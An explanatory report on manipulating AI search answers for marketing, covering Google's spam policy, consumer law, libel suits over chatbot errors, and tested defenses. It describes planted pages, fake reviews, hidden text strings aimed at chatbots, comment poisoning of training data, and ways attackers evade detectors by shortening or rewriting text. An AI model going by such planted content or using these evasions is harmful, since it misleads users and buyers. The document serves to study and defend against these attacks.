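Until May 2026, Google defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating its search systems to rank content highly. On May 15 it added attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search to the definition. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this extended the wording without creating new kinds of offense. Google said it had already been enforcing the rule. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the change came after the BBC's investigation, which included the hot-dog test.

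Google's usual penalties hurt a website's owner, but an agency that posts on other people's sites risks much less. Google's policy also covers only Google Search, so a page that manipulates only ChatGPT's answers doesn't break it.

The more detailed rules still concern links. Google treats a paid article as link spam if its links pass on ranking credit, but accepts the links if the publisher marks them as sponsored or "nofollow". An AI system can still read and repeat the praise around a marked link. The new definition is broad enough to cover such an article, but Google would have to judge whether somebody wrote it to manipulate AI answers or to reach ordinary readers.

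Google's rule against outside content that exploits a well-known site's reputation is now weaker for searches from the European Economic Area. For those searches, Google may rank the offending pages on their own merits, separately from the rest of the site. For searches from elsewhere, Google's staff can still penalize the pages, so a European publisher can still lose its ranking among readers outside the area.

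It is hard to tell how much Google has enforced the AI clause. Search Engine Roundtable reported in June that a general spam update had finished rolling out, but Google doesn't publish a list of the sites these updates demote. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it tries to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources and covert influence, but this statement describes a defense and doesn't give website owners a rule they could look up.

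### American and European consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, whether the text was written by a person or an AI model. It also forbids a company to present a review site it controls as independent. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on those who knowingly break the rule, and agencies that sell fake reviews can be liable as well as their clients.

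A peptide seller who posed as a happy customer would probably be breaking American law, either under this rule or under the general ban on deceptive advertising. Shopify's lists differ because they appear under Shopify's own name. The legal test is whether a page misleads its readers, and it is not obvious how that applies when the page names its author but a chatbot repeats its claims without doing so. Bailyn's statements on other clients' blogs are an intermediate case. If readers would take them for independent opinions, the connection between the companies should probably be disclosed.

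The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans several of these tactics outright. A trader may not pose as a consumer, commission fake reviews, or pay for editorial content without making the payment clear. National authorities enforce the ban, and the maximum fine for serious violations across several countries must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries. The directive also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but a company that buys a placement pays the publisher or agency, not the AI company.

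The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms instead. They must label advertisements and give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. The declaration helps if the seller is honest, and gives the platform grounds to act against a seller who isn't. No American or European authority is known to have fined any of the companies described here over an AI answer.

### Publicity, corrections and libel

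Many marketers regard most of this work as ordinary publicity. Aleyda Solis, an SEO agency founder who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for its investigation, complained that the article didn't distinguish brands that deserve to appear in an answer from brands that don't. Large advertising groups, including Omnicom, sell GEO openly. Omnicom's *The Connective Engine* calls it China's most urgent marketing frontier.

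Solis's distinction is reasonable, but an agency has an obvious interest in believing its clients deserve to appear. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes tests that depend less on the merits of the product: whether the content is truthful, whether its commercial purpose is visible, whether the method is legitimate and whether the effort is proportionate. A supplement maker that puts its laboratory results on its own website would pass easily, while an agency that places true but unlabelled praise on ten blogs would fail because the commercial purpose is hidden.

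Some people in the trade doubt that GEO needs special techniques. Dan Houy closed Lorelight, his tool for tracking brands in AI answers, in October 2025 after concluding that the brands that did well had good content, a strong reputation and coverage in respected publications, which they would also have needed to rank well in search. His view is more credible than most because he gave up a business over it.

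People also try to influence AI answers because the answers are unfair to them. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Bing's chatbot, and other chatbots later tended to describe him unfavorably. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* how Roose got them to describe him more favorably, using a plea to AI systems on his website and strings of text that people couldn't read. Roose was testing the method for an article, but a company could easily be tempted to do the same if a chatbot made false accusations about it to customers.

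Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview said that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers canceled contracts because of the false claim, and is seeking at least $110 million. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

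In an earlier case, Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realized that the claim was untrue. Walters also couldn't show that the claim had harmed him. Wolf River's case may be stronger on that point, since the company says it can name contracts it lost. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over its chatbot's false statements about him, but they settled in August 2025, so the case set no precedent.

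These suits are about errors that nobody is known to have planted. If a competitor had planted the accusation against Wolf River, the company could sue the competitor on more familiar grounds, provided it could find out who was responsible.

### How common and how profitable

Estimates of the market's size differ widely. Analysys' *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) valued Chinese GEO at 250 million yuan in January 2026 and forecast 3 billion for 2026 and 9 billion for 2027. Lü's newspaper opinion piece, *治理AI“藏广告”,需要“内外兼修”*, gives more than 4.2 billion yuan for 2025, about 17 times Analysys' January figure, without naming a source. The two estimates may cover different things, because an ordinary press release can count as GEO if the agency calls it that.

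Analysys also rates GEO agencies and advises companies to use its ratings, so it benefits if companies expect the market to grow. Investors have a stake too, and by late March 2026, shares in several Chinese companies connected with GEO had risen more than 50% since the start of the year, according to China Trade News (2026). None of these figures separates honest optimization from undisclosed promotion or fraud.

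Case reports show that the trade exists, is cheap to enter and attracts real customers. They can't be used to estimate what share of companies buy placements, because reporters hear from agencies that want attention and moderators who have caught someone, but rarely from companies that paid and saw no change.

Profit is even harder to judge. Bailyn says that 44% of his clients' referrals now come from AI platforms, but he sells the service and his clients chose it. PPC Land cites one study in which visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely as ordinary search visitors to become customers, and another that valued them at 4.4 times as much. Both studies come from companies that sell SEO tools, Ahrefs and Semrush, and neither company reports how many of those visitors came because of a planted page. He and colleagues could compare the sales ranks of Amazon products before and after their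 fake reviews disappeared, but these cases allow no such comparison for a brand that paid to get into AI answers.

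## Defenses tested on AI systems

Courts and regulators usually act long after an assistant has repeated a planted claim, so stopping such claims early depends largely on how the AI system treats the pages it reads. Researchers have proposed defenses for every stage from collecting training data to writing the answer. Most tests used attackers who did not know about the defense, but real sellers would learn about it and adapt, as counterfeiters did by keeping spare domains.

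### Detecting persuasive text

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, built a detector for product listings that argue instead of describing. In one of their examples, a fake customer's story about trying several car hoses, added to the listing for one of them, moved it from tenth place to first. The detector works as follows:

1. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step stories that end in a verdict.
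2. The system combines the five scores into one.
3. Two cheaper checks look for unnatural strings of text and for listings stuffed with words that match the search.
4. If any result exceeds its limit, the system moves the listing to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

The combined score is

$$S = \max\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j,\; 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)\Big)$$

where $s_j$ are the five scores, $w_j$ are fixed weights that add up to 1, and $m$ is the highest of the five scores. The second term applies only if $m$ is at least 0.65, and the limit for $S$ is 0.55. The hose listing scored 0.9 for its story, which gives 0.65, so the system demoted it. A listing whose highest score is 0.7 gets 0.53 from this term and will usually pass.

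The detector's main test used 1,152 texts produced with Jin's method, which generates fake reviews or an imaginary shopper's reasoning. With the detector, the share of attacked items in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked about as many attacks but did more harm to honest sellers. Between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest items lost their top-three place that way, while the detector displaced only 0.6%.

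The detector flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which matters because most listings are honest. If 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulative, the detector would catch about 93 of them and demote about 119 honest ones.

It also did much worse on other kinds of text:

| Text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Open appeals to invented authority or popularity | 100% |
| Fake customer review | 96% |
| Imaginary shopper's reasoning | 90% |
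| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Made-up statistics | 3% |
| Confident tone | 2% |
| List of every possible use | 1% |

Some of the texts that escaped detection, such as those with added statistics or a confident tone, got products into the top three only slightly more often than no attack. But the language model is designed not to judge whether a claim is true, so a page that misstates what a baby monitor can do in a calm tone would probably pass.

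Yu and colleagues only partly tested attackers who knew about the detector. Jin's texts are unusually long, and a simple length check caught 80–87% of them, so the researchers cut the texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones. This reduced the share of attacks that reached the top three from 51% to 17.5–19%. The detector at its normal setting barely lowered that further, to 15–19%. A seller can therefore evade the detector by using shorter, less effective text.

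The researchers did not test a seller who keeps rewriting until all five scores are low enough. Such rewriting got most listings in one style past the ranking prompt that Bagga and colleagues tested, but it also removed the hype.

### Demoting pages rewritten for AI systems

Some pages rewritten to attract citations contain no lies, instructions or odd text for a detector to find. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tried to demote such pages by training a small addition to the model that ranks search results. Each training example had an original page, its rewritten version, and another honest page on the same question. They trained the addition to favor both honest pages over the rewritten one.

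For each page $d$, the training looks at

$$r(d) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of the ranking model's preference that the page gets before and after the change. If a page's share falls from 30% to 10%, $r$ is about −1.1. Training pushes $r$ for the rewritten page below $r$ for the honest pages. It also keeps the values for the two honest pages close together, so that their order relative to each other changes little.

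The researchers also had an AI model compare practice answers that relied on a rewritten page with answers that did not, and turn the differences into advice about warning signs and when to disregard them. The model that composes the answer received this advice with every question. The whole defense needed only 36 practice cases.

One defense combines a new ranking model with guidance for the model that writes the answer. In 616 test cases, each with one rewritten page and nine others, it cut the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50% to 6% on average across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple warning in the prompt cut it only to 47%. With the full defense, the models used slightly more of the honest sources, and answer quality barely changed. With GPT-5.5, either the ranking model or the guidance alone cut the rate from 45% to about 10%, but the guidance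 alone also made the model use fewer honest sources.

The weakness is that the definition of an attack also covers honest rewriting. A supplement maker that rewrote its real laboratory results as a clearer page would be doing what the "attackers" did, and would presumably lose its place in the answer. The measure of honest sources would miss this loss because it counts only pages that nobody rewrote for the test. Yu's detector was more lenient, flagging only 1.7% of harmless changes in style.

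Li and colleagues left four of the seven rewriting methods out of training, and the defense still worked, though less consistently against two of them. All seven are existing methods, so the test doesn't cover a seller who keeps rewriting until the new ranking model accepts the page.

### Checking claims before ranking

A system can also look for evidence instead of suspicious writing. In the shopping tests by Wen and colleagues, one defense had the model weigh the support for important claims before ranking products. Results improved for two of the three models. Qwen's top three included a best-matching product in 70% of cases with the check, up from 61%, and Gemma's results improved slightly. Devstral's figure fell from 48% to 43%.

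Merely asking for reasons and citations was riskier. It cut Gemma's figure from 68% to 50%.

The check helps if it makes the model identify a flaw that a seller's page hides, but the model may still rank the product highly. In a separate analysis of Gemma's answers without the check, the flawed product reached the top three 93% of the time when Gemma missed the flaw and 59% of the time when Gemma identified it. The misleading pages were not designed to beat the check, and a seller who knew about it could plant supporting evidence on a second site.

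### Leaving out user-generated pages

Ignoring sites where anyone can post is a much simpler defense. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested this by blocking eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in the research agent Co-STORM. This removes the pages that the paper's attack depends on. The agent did not search for replacements, so it found 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

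The reports' average score from an AI grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this grader mostly measures how well the model writes, so it could miss the loss of useful first-hand advice. They tested only one agent. An attacker who knew about the block could use a forum that isn't on the list, or pay for an article on a news site.

Filters that look for odd text did badly. A common type measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and rejects text that scores too high. The planted recommendations scored lower than real posts because an AI model had written them in smooth prose, so the filter would have rejected real users' posts and kept the advertising. Even a filter that looked for unusually smooth text would have ranked a planted extract as more suspicious than a genuine one only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

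Checking the finished report didn't help either, because successful attacks changed little of it. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

Having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it screened only user-generated pages. The researchers calculated these increases but did not test how many planted posts the screening would catch.

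### Answering from separate pages

Robust aggregation is meant to limit how much a few pages can change the answer, whereas the defenses above all try to recognize bad pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that has the model answer from each page separately and then combines what the answers have in common. For 38% of one set of news questions, the researchers proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of pages.

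Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, improved on this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question once from each page, without seeing the others.
2. Another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
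4. The model writes the final answer from that group alone.

Suppose somebody asks which herb has the best evidence for protecting the liver, and the system retrieves five pages. Three genuine pages name milk thistle, and two planted pages name an herb that its seller has just started to market. The defense keeps only the largest consistent group, which is the three genuine pages, so the model writes its answer without the planted ones.

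If the seller replaces one of the honest pages with a third planted page, the planted pages become the largest group, and the system discards the two honest ones. This is worse than having no defense, because an ordinary assistant would at least have read the honest pages.

The planted pages don't always need to be a majority. If the question is which brand is best, three honest reviewers might each prefer a different one, and two planted pages that agree would then form the largest group.

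Shen and colleagues ran their tests on factual questions and short biographies, not on shopping. The table shows the share of news questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly from ten pages, one of which could contain a planted instruction.

| Method | No attack | Top-ranked page altered | Bottom-ranked page altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
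| Largest consistent group | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The new method barely reduced accuracy. On biographies without an attack, it scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 with no defense and 61 for RobustRAG, which loses detail when it combines long answers. But the new method requires a separate model call for every page.

The researchers' proof covers an attacker who knows the method, which is unusual among these defenses. But it assumes that the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the pages, that the system retrieves enough pages, and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the limit on the attacker's share rises to just under half. A planted page that adds a name without disputing anything, like the Reddit comment about the invented restaurant Sol Azteca, might not count as a contradiction.

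With 50 pages per question, the method instead draws small samples that favor highly ranked pages. It still did fairly well when an attacker controlled 40% of the pages, but those were the lowest-ranked ones. With the weights in the researchers' main tests, each page counts 10% less than the one above it, so the bottom 20 pages together have less than 4% of the total weight and the top five have 41%. A seller whose listicles rank well would therefore be much more dangerous than the 40% figure suggests.

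Newer work can start from similarly mild attacks. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) corrupts 20% of eight pages, rounded down, which is a single page.

A real campaign can be much larger. When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant to rank road-bike brands, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers mentioned the network's client or its "one king and four queens" hierarchy in their titles. Some of those pages may have been independent, but if most were not, a method that trusts the largest group could have made the answer worse.

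### Treating linked accounts as one source

Robust aggregation would be more useful if it counted publishers instead of pages. A system that could trace all three planted pages about the seller's herb to one agency could count them as one source and keep the two honest pages. This follows from the calculation that five copies of a report provide no more evidence than one.

Tang and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind:

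- AI companies should merge copies and near-identical titles before writing an answer, treat pages from a coordinated group as dependent evidence, and consider an account's history as well as the site that hosts it.
- Platforms should screen accounts, not single articles, for the signs of coordination that the researchers used to find the network, such as copied titles.
- Regulators should pursue agencies and their pools of accounts instead of individual articles.

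The researchers did not test whether any of these proposals would change an assistant's answers. The closest evidence comes from Metales and colleagues, who found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted far fewer false claims when told in a note that several reports came from one wire story. Without such a note, an AI system would have to discover these links itself.

Merging near-identical titles would catch only part of the network, because just 14% of its placements had a close match on another account. Filtering accounts by their behavior would catch more but could hurt honest publishers. The researchers' rule for finding network accounts also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, which they had to set aside.

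An agency that knew about the rule could evade it by using a separate account for each client, rewording every title and spreading its articles over several weeks. But it would then need more accounts and could no longer publish a whole campaign in a day, which is the main argument for trying account-level defenses.

### Cleaning the training data

Graf and colleagues suggest three defenses against planted comments in training data. A developer could remove comments when it extracts text from a page, or filter them more strictly than the article. It could give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. It could also flag pages that have gained comments between crawls.

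The researchers tested none of these three defenses. Removing comments would stop the attack they studied, even if the attacker knew about the defense, but it would also remove honest advice. Comparing pages over time would flag any page with an active discussion, and it can't help with a page the crawler has never saved before. A seller could get around all three defenses by paying for sponsored articles.

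In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the only protection against planted text came from ordinary filters and instruction tuning, which were not designed for that purpose.

Website software may be an easier place to intervene. WordPress runs 85% of the pages where the researchers found comments. On their private test sites, WordPress's default settings allowed anonymous posting, and all three automated tools they tried could leave comments. Requiring an account by default would make spamming harder on a large part of the web, though it would not stop a determined spammer.

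### What AI companies disclose

AI companies say much less about their defenses than these researchers do. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have commented on attempts to manipulate their systems, but their statements don't include what share of manipulation the companies catch or how many honest pages they reject.

Across the same 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 0.4% of the sources cited by OpenAI's research agent and 12.1% of those cited by Google's, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. OpenAI may deliberately avoid such pages, or its search may rarely return them.

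Yu and colleagues report that SCI-Defense is already in commercial use at TopCited.ai, one of the organizations behind their study, but their published results come from offline tests.

### Counterparts from search

Most of these ideas have a close relative among the defenses against search spam.

| Search defense | Nearest counterpart for AI systems | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading trust from vetted sites | Giving more weight to highly ranked pages | Tests on factual questions, but no known test of trust spread from vetted publishers |
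| Ignoring visitors' links | Leaving out user-generated pages or comments | Tested on one research agent, not on training data |
| Demoting spam pages | Detecting persuasive or rewritten text | Laboratory tests, mostly against attackers unaware of the defense |
| Removing a whole campaign | Removing linked accounts or counting them as one source | No known test |
| Cutting off card payments | Blocking payments for undisclosed placements | No known test |

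People could adapt TrustRank's method by vetting a few hundred publishers and letting trust spread through their links. This would give new companies little weight, as TrustRank did with good sites that few others linked to. Shen's use of search rankings is a rough substitute for this method, and it lets in whatever spam the search engine has missed.

A platform could test account removal fairly easily by finding 50 campaigns, removing the accounts behind a random half of them, and comparing how often assistants named each group's clients over the next few months. Unlike most field studies of AI answers, this would show whether the removal caused any difference. It would also show how quickly the agencies returned.

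A payment cutoff would have to target the agency's fees, because the products are usually legal. A test purchase, like the two articles that Tang and colleagues ordered, could reveal which account receives the money. Somebody would then have to persuade the payment company that the placement broke the law, which is easier where the law bans unlabelled advertising, as in China and the European Union.
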